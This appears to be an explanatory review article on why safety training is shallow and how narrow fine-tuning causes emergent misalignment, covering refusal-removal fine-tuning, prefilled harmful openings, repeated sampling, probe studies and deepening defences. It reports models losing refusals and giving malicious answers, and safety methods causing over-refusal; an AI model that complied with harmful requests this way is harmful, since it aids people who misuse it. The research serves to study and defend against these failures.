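# Why safety training is easy to remove while narrow fine-tuning spreads widely: reconciling shallow alignment with emergent misalignment

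## The two findings and why they seem to conflict

Shallow safety alignment and emergent misalignment are two experimental findings about how further training changes a large language model. The first is that a few steps of extra training can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, apparently because the training that produced the refusals mostly changed how replies begin. The second is that training a model on one narrow kind of bad material, such as computer code with security holes, can lead it to give malicious or dangerous answers on unrelated subjects. Each finding is plausible alone, but they seem to conflict because the first suggests that training changes a model only superficially, while the second suggests that it changes the model deeply.

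### Basic concepts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first phase of building a model, developers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next token well across a vast body of text. The resulting base model can continue documents of any kind, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author who has to model the psychology of many characters. Alignment training then turns the base model into an aligned model, an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods: training on example replies, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct preference optimization, which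 uses pairs of better and worse replies.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller and more specific set of data. Alignment training is itself a form of fine-tuning, but in most of the experiments behind the two findings, researchers take a model that has already been aligned and fine-tune it on other data. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. It replaces each d × k weight matrix W that it adapts with W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the trainable part can be as small as 0.01% of the model's size.

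As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's embedding (the numbers that represent the token at the input) and the outputs of all previous layers. A direction in activation space is a fixed pattern across those numbers, and the amount of it present can track a property such as whether the model is about to refuse. Researchers can add or remove a direction while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues (2024) described a refusal direction that causes refusals when added and stops them when removed.

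Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average extra surprise of an observer who expects outcomes to follow the second distribution when they actually follow the first, and it is zero when the two are identical. Comparing a model's next-token probabilities before and after training in this way shows how much training changed what the model would write at a given point in a text.

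### Shallow safety alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "shallow" for safety alignment that changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, enough to produce an opening such as "I cannot". The researchers measured the KL divergence between aligned and base models at each token position and found that it was concentrated in those first few tokens. They also showed that brief fine-tuning can undo the alignment. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned open-weight model, on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the share of test requests it answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six gradient steps (updates to the weights).

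Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which declines to explain how to rob a bank. They trained it with LoRA for 200 steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The fine-tuned model began its reply to the bank robbery request with advice on planning. The same amount of training on school mathematics problems left the refusal in place, so benign fine-tuning does not always remove it. Cao and colleagues also measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model answers with the requested help, in 138 versions of eight chat models, all fine-tuned on benign data. It rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them.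 *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still lists deep alignment as an open problem.

### Emergent misalignment

The second finding comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security vulnerability. The user in these examples does not ask for insecure code and the assistant gives no warning, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues explain in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). In conversations unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied in response to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice.

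How often it did so depends heavily on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures as 20% of sampled answers to 8 selected questions and 6% of those to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, so that gibberish is not counted. The share of answers that meet both conditions is the broad misalignment rate. Even on the eight selected questions, four in five answers did not count as misaligned, but it was startling that training on code could produce any misaligned answers to questions about dinner guests or boredom.

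Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the vulnerable code stayed the same but the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Giordani (2025) reports in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the assistant's replies in the two datasets are identical and only the framing in the user's message differs. Fine-tuning on the teaching version produced little or no broad misalignment. However, Dubiński and colleagues later drew misaligned answers from such a model with prompts that resembled its training data, and Nadaf did not find the contrast between the two datasets in judged answers from a smaller model. If the original contrast holds, the insecure code cannot be the whole cause, and something about the circumstances in which the assistant supplies it must matter too.

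Later work has qualified the claim that narrow fine-tuning spreads widely. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activations that test prompts and training prompts produce in a model before the harmful fine-tuning. The closer a test prompt was to the average of the training prompts, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Researchers can therefore estimate before fine-tuning where the misalignment will be stronger. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further and argues that the effect is brittle, because apparently minor properties of the training data, such as reply length, can alter how fast misalignment goes away.

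### The apparent contradiction

The conflict between the findings rests on an argument that people seldom write out. It has five premises.

1. If a few steps of training can remove a disposition, the disposition is shallow.
2. If a disposition shows itself on subjects that its training data never mentioned, the disposition is deep.
3. Alignment training produces dispositions that a few steps of training can remove.
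4. Narrow fine-tuning produces dispositions that show themselves on subjects its data never mentioned.
5. Alignment training and narrow fine-tuning are the same kind of training, since each adjusts the weights of a pretrained model to make certain replies more probable.

So one kind of training produces both shallow and deep dispositions. This is puzzling but not contradictory, because the same procedure might have a weak effect in one case and a lasting effect in another. Bad conduct may be easier to instil than good conduct.

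A result from OpenAI makes that way out look much less attractive. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on benign examples. After 200 examples, the misalignment had disappeared, at least on the questions the team used to detect it. So emergent misalignment is also easy to remove. It counts as deep under premise 2 but shallow under premise 1, and if nothing can be both, at least one of the premises must be false.

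The premises seem to conflict because they use the same pair of words for two different quantities. Premise 1 is about effort, meaning how many steps, examples or altered weights it takes to change a behaviour. Premise 2 is about reach, meaning the range of prompts on which the behaviour differs afterwards. The two need not rise and fall together. For example, two taps in a phone's language setting switch almost all the text on the screen from English to Finnish, and two more switch it back. The taps don't rewrite the phone's software, and the Finnish text was already stored on it. Typing five hundred names into the address book, by contrast, takes an evening and changes only one list.

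There is some evidence that language models have settings of this sort. Wang and colleagues made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers by adding a single direction to its activations, without changing its weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Whether ordinary fine-tuning works by shifting a setting that already exists is a separate question that the analogy cannot answer.

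*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information is needed to adapt a model to a task. Its measure, written C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of δ on task T when given access to the model's weights θ. No procedure can compute this length exactly, but any working program puts an upper limit on it. On some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, so the figure does not carry over to refusals. The result does show how a small addition can produce a complex ability when the pretrained weights already hold most of what the ability requires.

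Researchers also use "depth" for two things other than cost and reach. Token-position depth is how far into a reply the effect of training extends, which is what Qi and colleagues measured. Representational depth is how far training changes what a model's internal states encode, as opposed to how the model turns those states into output. For instance, a model's internal states might encode a request's harmfulness as clearly as before, even though the model no longer begins its reply with a refusal. Measuring one of these four quantities therefore doesn't determine the other three.

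### Accounts of the results

Four explanations recur in the literature. On the erosion account, which Giordani defends, narrow fine-tuning wears away the earlier alignment, so the base model's behaviour returns. On the persona account, narrow fine-tuning shifts the model to another of the characters it already represents. On the readout account, fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm intact and changes only how that recognition affects its behaviour. On the selection account, post-training (all training after pretraining) adds little and mostly selects among behaviours that pretraining made available.

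The accounts started from different observations. Cao and colleagues, whose results support the readout account, studied lost refusals. Giordani set out to explain the insecure-code experiment, which was also one aim of Marks and colleagues. In support of the persona account, Marks and colleagues argue that a person who slips vulnerabilities into someone's code unasked is probably careless or malicious, whereas a person who writes the same code on request is only following instructions, so the two datasets are evidence for different characters. Li and colleagues reject this reading. The selection account comes from a general hypothesis about adapting models, which holds that they learn nearly all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Some of the accounts are compatible, because a shift of persona could be one form of selection.

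The two literatures may also measure different things. Studies of lost refusals give a model harmful requests and count how often it complies. Studies of emergent misalignment mostly ask open-ended questions, many of them innocent, and count malicious answers. A model could do badly on the first test because it complies too readily, yet never produce malicious content that wasn't requested. Domingues and colleagues treat the two as related but distinct failures, and note that reported rates of emergent misalignment vary with the questions, the judge and the thresholds. If the failures are largely independent, a model's score on one test is a poor predictor of its score on the other, and part of the apparent conflict comes from comparing figures on different scales.

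## Safety training that changes mostly the first words of a reply

Qi and colleagues found evidence that safety training acts on the start of a reply. They compared base and aligned versions of two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The test set was HEx-PHI, which has 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply was harmful.

The aligned models almost always refused in similar words. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma opened 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues then tried these openings on the base models. Base Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions when it wrote the whole reply, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced base Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Other stock openings worked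 less well, but even the weakest reduced base Llama-2's rate to 16.4%.

The likely reason is that text which begins with a refusal seldom goes on to contain what was refused, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore produce good test results just by making a refusal the most probable opening, without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

### Measuring the change token by token

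To find out whether aligned models had taken this route, Qi and colleagues computed the KL divergence between aligned and base model at each position k of a reply:

D(k) = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · ln [ π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the reply before position k, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For y, Qi and colleagues used harmful answers generated with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. D(k) therefore measures how differently the two models would continue a harmful answer that is already k − 1 tokens long, and the difference was concentrated in the first few tokens. Low values at later positions mean that the aligned model, once past the opening of a harmful answer, continues it much as the base model would. If y were a refusal, low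 values there would be harmless, because both models would keep refusing.

A toy example makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose that a reply begins with a single choice between refusing and complying. The aligned model refuses 98% of the time and the base model 20% of the time, and after a compliant opening the two continue identically. At the first choice,

D(1) = 0.98 ln(0.98/0.20) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.80) ≈ 1.56 − 0.07 ≈ 1.48 nats,

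and at every later position of a harmful answer the divergence is zero. An ordinary safety test would find a large improvement, because harmful replies fall from 80% to 2%. Yet anyone who can fix the opening gets the base model back. So does anyone patient enough to ask repeatedly, since a hundred independent attempts have an 87% chance of yielding at least one compliant opening.

The results for real models are less clear-cut. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases, and with forty tokens it did so in 57.0%. That is a serious failure for a model that is otherwise almost always safe, but even with forty tokens the model did not produce harmful output in 43% of cases, so its safety training had some effect beyond the opening. Per-token divergence measures only the model's output, so it does not show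 what the model's internal states still encode about the request.

### Why a few steps of fine-tuning are enough

The same measurements help explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. In the six-step experiment with 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful replies rose from 22.4% to 76.4% between the second and fourth steps, which was more than half of the total rise.

Fine-tuning minimises a loss that, for each token of the training text, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is therefore largest on the tokens the model gave the lowest probability. In a harmful answer, an aligned model gives the lowest probability to the opening tokens, so fine-tuning pushes hardest where safety training had made most of its changes. In the toy example, the loss at a compliant opening is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, compared with 0.2 for the base model. Qi and colleagues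 found that the first few tokens had the highest loss and the largest gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and that the model's predictions moved furthest from their starting point there.

If this is right, holding the opening in place should block most of the damage, and Qi and colleagues built a fine-tuning objective to test that. It multiplies the gradient at position t by a weight

w_t = 2σ(β_t · [ln π_aligned(y_t) − ln π_θ(y_t)]),

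where σ is the logistic function, π_θ is the model in training and both probabilities are conditional on the preceding text. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the model in training comes to favour a token more than the aligned model did. A larger β_t makes it shrink sooner. The researchers set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and only 0.1 for the rest. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 4.6% of the test instructions, against 88.9% with the standard objective. For Gemma the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. On three harmless tasks the constrained models kept most of what ordinary fine-tuning would have gained.

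This is good evidence that much of the safety behaviour in these two models depends on the first words of the reply. The constrained objective is a limited defence because whoever runs the fine-tuning has to choose it. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can use it, but can't impose it on people who download the weights. The method also protects the effect of safety training on the first words without extending that effect further into the reply.

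### Why safety training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues offered an informal explanation. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example replies, and people do not naturally write replies that begin to explain a crime and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on replies the model generates. Once the model opens almost every reply with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would follow one. In the toy example, only one sampled reply in fifty would provide any information about the continuation.

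This explanation assumes that training never shows the model a harmful answer in progress. But when developers use direct preference optimization (DPO) for safety training, the rejected reply in each pair is often a complete harmful answer. Something else would have to explain why training on such pairs changes mostly the first words of a reply.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a more general argument. Young considers training that minimises the expected harm of a complete reply, plus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let h_t be the expected harm of the reply given its first t tokens. Young proves that position t contributes to the gradient only to the extent that the choice of token there changes h_t. If the first k tokens determine how harmful the reply will be, all later positions contribute nothing. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon.

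If every compliant opening in the toy example leads to a harmful answer, the horizon is the first choice. Young measures how much a position matters by the variance in harm that it resolves. Under the base model, this is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 at the first choice and zero everywhere else. After training, it is 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 at the first choice, so the signal fades even there as the model improves. Qi and colleagues argued instead that harmful continuations are too rare to attract a penalty, but Young's result would hold even if they were common, because the later words no longer affect the score.

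The result is exact only when the opening completely determines the harm, and Llama-2-7B-Chat's partial recoveries show that it does not. Young covers intermediate cases by showing that the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of the variance that position resolves. The argument is weaker when it moves from where the training signal arises to where the model changes. Young's calculation of how far the trained model ends up from the base model treats each position as if it had its own parameters. In a real language model, the same weights produce the predictions at every position, so an update that originates in the opening can also alter later words. Emergent misalignment shows that such side effects can spread widely.

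Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace shallowness to autoregressive consistency, the base model's tendency to continue a reply as it began. Formally, beyond some position t_c, the base model gives each next token of the training reply a probability above 1 − ε. When a token's probability is already that close to 1, small changes to the weights barely move it. The gradient of the next-token distribution is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores. Late tokens therefore contribute little to the gradient. The paper proves that this remains true over a fixed number of training steps, so the model's late predictions stay close to those of the base model. The result covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, provided that training starts from the base model, the steps are small and the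 relevant derivatives are bounded.

How much this explains depends on ε. If the base model gives a late token a probability of 0.99, the bound is about 0.14C, which is real suppression. At 0.5 the bound is C, which would hold for any distribution. When Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then settled at roughly 0.5. They acknowledge that this supports only a "soft" version of their assumption. An average of 0.5 can include many near-certain tokens, so the mechanism probably operates at some positions, but the theorem does not show that it explains the whole pattern.

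An earlier paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), attributes shallowness to autoregressive training in general. Bach and colleagues argue that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes the gradient. They also argue that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that matter for them receive a signal from many terms of the loss. They don't prove either mechanism, and the argument seems to apply equally to pretraining, which uses the same token-by-token loss yet plainly teaches models to write well far into a document. An explanation of shallow safety training needs some feature that distinguishes refusals from other things a model learns. Young supplies one, as do Lyu and colleagues.

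Their measurements are still useful because they show the same pattern outside the models that Qi and colleagues studied. In a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, the divergence between the aligned and base versions fell from about 1.8 early in the reply to about 0.5 later.

### Training that reaches further into the reply

If models don't learn to abandon a harmful answer because they never see examples of it, the obvious remedy is to train them on such examples. Qi and colleagues wrote 256, each combining a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time an example was drawn, the model was trained to refuse from the start. The other half, it was given the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained to continue with the refusal. The researchers note that the resulting text is incoherent, and no person would write it. To preserve the model's other behavior,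 they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with Llama-2-7B-Chat's own answers.

Divergence from the base model increased at later token positions. When five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the rate of harmful output fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With forty tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

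Young's analysis suggests why such examples work. Young adds a penalty for failing to turn back after a harmful beginning, and takes these beginnings from an outside source instead of the model's own output. Beyond the harm horizon, the penalty raises the log-odds of turning back by a fixed amount β. If the base model would turn back with a probability of 1% at some point, a β of 5 raises that to 60% and produces a divergence from the base model of about 2.1 nats at that position. On this analysis, training can have a deep effect if developers accept the added divergence, but standard objectives provide no incentive for it.

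A small chance of turning back at each step adds up over a long answer. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) models a reply as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one, and treats refusal as an absorbing state that the model never leaves. If a model had a 5% chance of refusing at each token of a harmful answer, only about 8% of such answers would survive for fifty tokens. The weak spot is the assumption that refusal is permanent. Lyu and colleagues disrupted replies at random later points, after the model had begun to refuse, and found that a short harmful passage often drew it back into complying. They then compared three ways of giving Llama-2-7B-Chat further training, with harmful passages 50 tokens long:

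| Further training | Harmful output, passage at the start | Harmful output, passage after a refusal has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from harmful openings, as in Qi and colleagues | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery at the most damaging of 32 random points | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Training on harmful openings only partly carried over to disruptions later in a reply. Lyu and colleagues conclude that extending safety training beyond the first words is an incomplete goal on its own, and that models should learn to recover wherever a reply goes wrong.

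Bach and colleagues instead penalised tokens that the base model favours more than the aligned model does. Most of these were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were explicitly harmful. Their training cut the rate of harmful output after a supplied opening from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

All of these methods change the training examples or the objective. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept the standard DPO loss and changed the order of the data. They scored each preference pair by whether the untrained model's answer was closer to the safe reply or the unsafe one, then trained in three stages from easy pairs to hard ones. DPO penalises departures from a reference model, and they replaced that reference with the current model at the end of each stage. They started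 with versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi 1.5 that had 8 to 9 billion weights and whose built-in safety behaviour had been removed.

They measure depth by how much training suppresses each token in an unsafe answer, calculated as the logarithm of the token's probability before training minus the logarithm afterwards. Averaged over positions 20 to 100 and over the three models, suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged curriculum. In natural logarithms, this means a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,100 times less likely with the curriculum. Harmful replies to unfamiliar requests fell from 23.5% to 9.9%.

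Standard DPO's 27-fold reduction in token probability deep inside an unsafe answer is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary preference training leaves later positions untouched. Suppression differs from divergence because it measures the change in one particular token's probability at each position, not where that probability went. The measurements also come from low-rank training on unusual starting models. Even so, they suggest that the theorems of Young and of Lyu and colleagues describe a tendency whose strength depends on the training method.

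The curriculum also seems to have increased suppression overall more than it changed how suppression was distributed across token positions. Total suppression over the first 128 tokens roughly tripled, while suppression at positions 20 to 100 grew 2.7 times. Renewing the reference model may have contributed to the increase, because it lets the model move further from its starting point than a fixed reference would. Even with deeper suppression, the staged models still produced harmful output in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model, when the researchers supplied a harmful opening.

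### Sustained divergence in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, give safety training more text to act on. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned such models on 100 examples of reasoning about whether a request is harmful. They then applied reinforcement learning with separate rewards for assessing the request's safety, keeping the reasoning and answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and offering something useful. After this training, the models' divergence from the base model stayed high throughout replies to harmful requests and low on general tasks.

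The original explanation would roughly predict this sustained divergence, since the rewards apply to the reasoning as well as the answer. But the divergence can also arise simply because the model has learned to write a safety analysis before each refusal, which makes its words differ from its base model's at almost every position whether or not the analysis influences the outcome.

One study gives reason to doubt that it usually does. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models. A simple classifier could predict whether a model would refuse or comply from its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one reply that ended in refusal and one that did not, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. They also cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled several answers from each.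 After the first fifth of the reasoning, the answers nearly always agreed with one another. The training-based safety methods they tested mostly made the models refuse more often, even when requests were harmless, without making them deliberate more. The experiments did not include *SAVeR²*, which may do better, but they show that a long stretch of altered text can follow from a decision made at the start.

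*ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately uses such early decisions by training the model to write an assessment and then an explicit decision before replying. This moves the divergence from the base model to the assessment and decision, away from the refusal phrase. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. Where the models diverge evidently depends on the format that training imposes.

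### Necessity, recipe and durability

Young describes shallowness as "a necessary consequence" of how gradient-based training works when the opening of a reply determines whether it is harmful. This is correct under the theorem's exact conditions, but experiments show that those conditions are easy to escape. Qi and colleagues did so with 256 odd-looking examples, and Kumar and colleagues did so by reordering the data and renewing the reference model. Generating text one token at a time does not confine changes to the opening either. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes a method that adjusts replies without retraining the model and spreads the divergence over all positions. Shallowness is best seen as a by-product of common training recipes. It persists because base models continue what they have begun and ordinary training data rarely contains a harmful answer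 that stops halfway.

Extending safety training deeper into a reply does not necessarily make it more durable. The model that Qi and colleagues trained on recovery examples held up better than the original when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safety behaviour. Bach and colleagues tested durability only against harmless fine-tuning. After that fine-tuning, their harmfulness score on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 21.4 for the original model and 4.4 for the deepened one, the same as they obtained with recovery examples. Token-position depth therefore explains part of why refusals are easy to remove. The rest must come from something that per-token divergence does not capture, since a model can learn to refuse at any point in a reply and still stop refusing when further training rewards compliance.

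## Fine-tuned models that stop refusing but still recognise harmful requests

A model that stops refusing may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may still make the distinction but refuse less. Refusal rates don't distinguish these two cases. For example, after the Alpaca training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps to plan a bank robbery, but its answer doesn't show whether the model still internally marks the request as harmful.

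Cao and colleagues examined the internal states of their 138 fine-tuned models. In all of them, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, the states at the end of the request separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before fine-tuning. The separation shrank at a later point, just before the reply begins.

### Frozen probes

Their instrument was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as its input. They ran each aligned model on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and recorded the residual stream h after every layer. For each layer they fitted a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score

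s(h) = w · h + b

was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. They then froze w and b and applied them to the same layer of each fine-tuned model, using 288 new requests of each kind.

Freezing the probe matters because a newly fitted one can adapt to the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning moved the information about harm to a different direction in activation space, a new probe would find it there and score well, even though whatever part of the model turned the old direction into a refusal would no longer receive it. A frozen probe scores well only if the information is still represented much as it was in the aligned model.

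Cao and colleagues report two measures of success. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It barely changes when two groups start far apart and move somewhat closer, so the researchers also measured the distance between the groups:

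d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

They divided d′ in the fine-tuned model by d′ in the aligned model. A ratio of 1 means that fine-tuning left the separation unchanged.

### The end of the request and the start of the reply

The software that runs a chat model wraps each request in a template whose closing tokens end the user's turn and begin the assistant's. Cao and colleagues applied their probes at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template, where the model predicts the first token of its reply.

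This choice follows Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found that at the end of the request, states cluster by whether the request is harmful, even when the model accepts it. At the end of the template, states cluster by whether the model refuses. They also added a question to a harmless request, asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same push makes a model refuse harmless requests.

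Cao and colleagues used five harmless datasets: Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions), Code-Alpaca (programming tasks), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exam questions). In the table, a model's refusal counts as weakened if its compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten points, as it did in 84 models.

| Frozen probe in the fine-tuned models | Request's last token | Template's last token |
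|---|---|---|
| Lowest AUROC in any model | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
| Median share of separation kept, refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median share of separation kept, refusal held | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Harmful requests missed at the old threshold, refusal weakened | at most 3% | median 39% |

On a scale where 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the bank robbery request scored 1.02 at the template's last token before fine-tuning. Its score fell to 0.52 after training on Alpaca. After training on GSM8K, it was still 1.01, and the model still refused.

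Other harmful requests drifted the same way, while harmless requests stayed where they were. Where refusal weakened, the gap between the average scores for harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 0.53 of its former size. The spread of scores grew by a factor of 1.30 because some requests moved much further than others. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives about 0.41, which accounts for most of the fall to 0.38.

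The more separation a model kept at the template's last token, the less its harmful compliance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 models. The pattern also holds for individual requests. On the same scale, the median score fell to 0.39 for requests that a model went on to answer and 0.62 for those it still refused. After the Alpaca training, the score for a request for tools that scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. The score for a request about stealing personal information stayed near 1, and the model refused. But the model also refused a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria, even though its score fell from 0.97 to 0.30, so a lower score is associated with compliance but does not guarantee it.

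The internal drift also comes early. Among LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, the separation had dropped to 0.50 after 25 steps, close to its final value of 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. We would expect this order if the drift helps cause the loss of refusals, but a common cause could also produce it. The drift also affects models differently. Qwen3-32B kept 57% to 76% of its separation in versions that refused less, whereas some versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 42% to 50% and became at most eight points more compliant.

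### How much the probes establish

Fine-tuning trains a model on replies, and the first word of a reply depends directly on the model's state at the template's last token, so fine-tuning on any subject is likely to disturb that state somewhat. To measure this general disturbance, Cao and colleagues used a frozen probe for an irrelevant property, whether a request is long or short. At the template's last token, this length probe kept a median of 0.72 of its separation in models where refusal held and 0.58 in models where it weakened. The harmfulness probe kept more than the length probe where refusal held and much less where it weakened, so general disturbance does not explain the result.

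When the researchers fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model that refused less, it recovered 0.67 of the original separation at the template's last token. The frozen probe recovered only 0.38, partly because fine-tuning rearranged the information and partly because some of the separation was lost even to a new linear probe.

The near-perfect scores at the request's last token may partly reflect differences in style, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from collections not used to train the probes, AUROC in the aligned models was only 0.83 to 0.96, and it was lower still for harmless requests written to look harmful. On these new collections, models that refused less kept a median of 0.84 of their separation between harmful and harmless requests at the request's last token, and 0.46 at the template's last token. Separation still falls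 less at the request's last token than at the template's, but the claim that fine-tuning leaves it untouched there is weaker.

A probe can also decode information that has no influence on the model's reply. Steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that models can use a harmfulness direction, but Cao and colleagues did not run such experiments on their fine-tuned models. "Recognise" here means only that harmful and harmless requests produce different internal states, which could be true of a model with no preference about harm. The probes test how the model classifies requests, not whether it has values such as honesty or concern for the user.

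### Recognition that predates safety training

Models seem to acquire most of their ability to recognise harmful requests before safety training, so the survival of this ability after fine-tuning is little evidence that safety training goes deep. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions. Probes could already decode harmfulness in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve the decoding.

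A transformer layer consists of an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the state at a single position. Weng and colleagues measured how much each module's output raised the scores of refusal words relative to compliance words, and how much larger this effect was for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Post-training strengthened this effect in the MLPs in all 18 pairs. The effect also moved later in the network, with the median share from the last quarter of the layers rising from 23% to 64%.

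Models fine-tuned on harmful data also still separate harmful from harmless requests, though this training does more damage. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained six aligned models on 100 harmful examples each. A frozen probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995. With its old threshold, however, the probe classified no more than 60% of requests correctly in 49 of 72 measurements. Three base models that had never undergone alignment separated the same requests almost as well as their aligned versions. AUROCs were 0.907 to 0.944 for the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned versions. A classifier that used only word counts reached about 0.84.

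So a high probe score after fine-tuning is mainly evidence that the model has kept what it learned in pretraining. It does not show that safety training had a lasting effect, because a model without any safety training would score nearly as well. Safety training more likely changed the connection between recognising harm and refusing, which is where Cao and colleagues found the change.

### Token-position depth and representational depth

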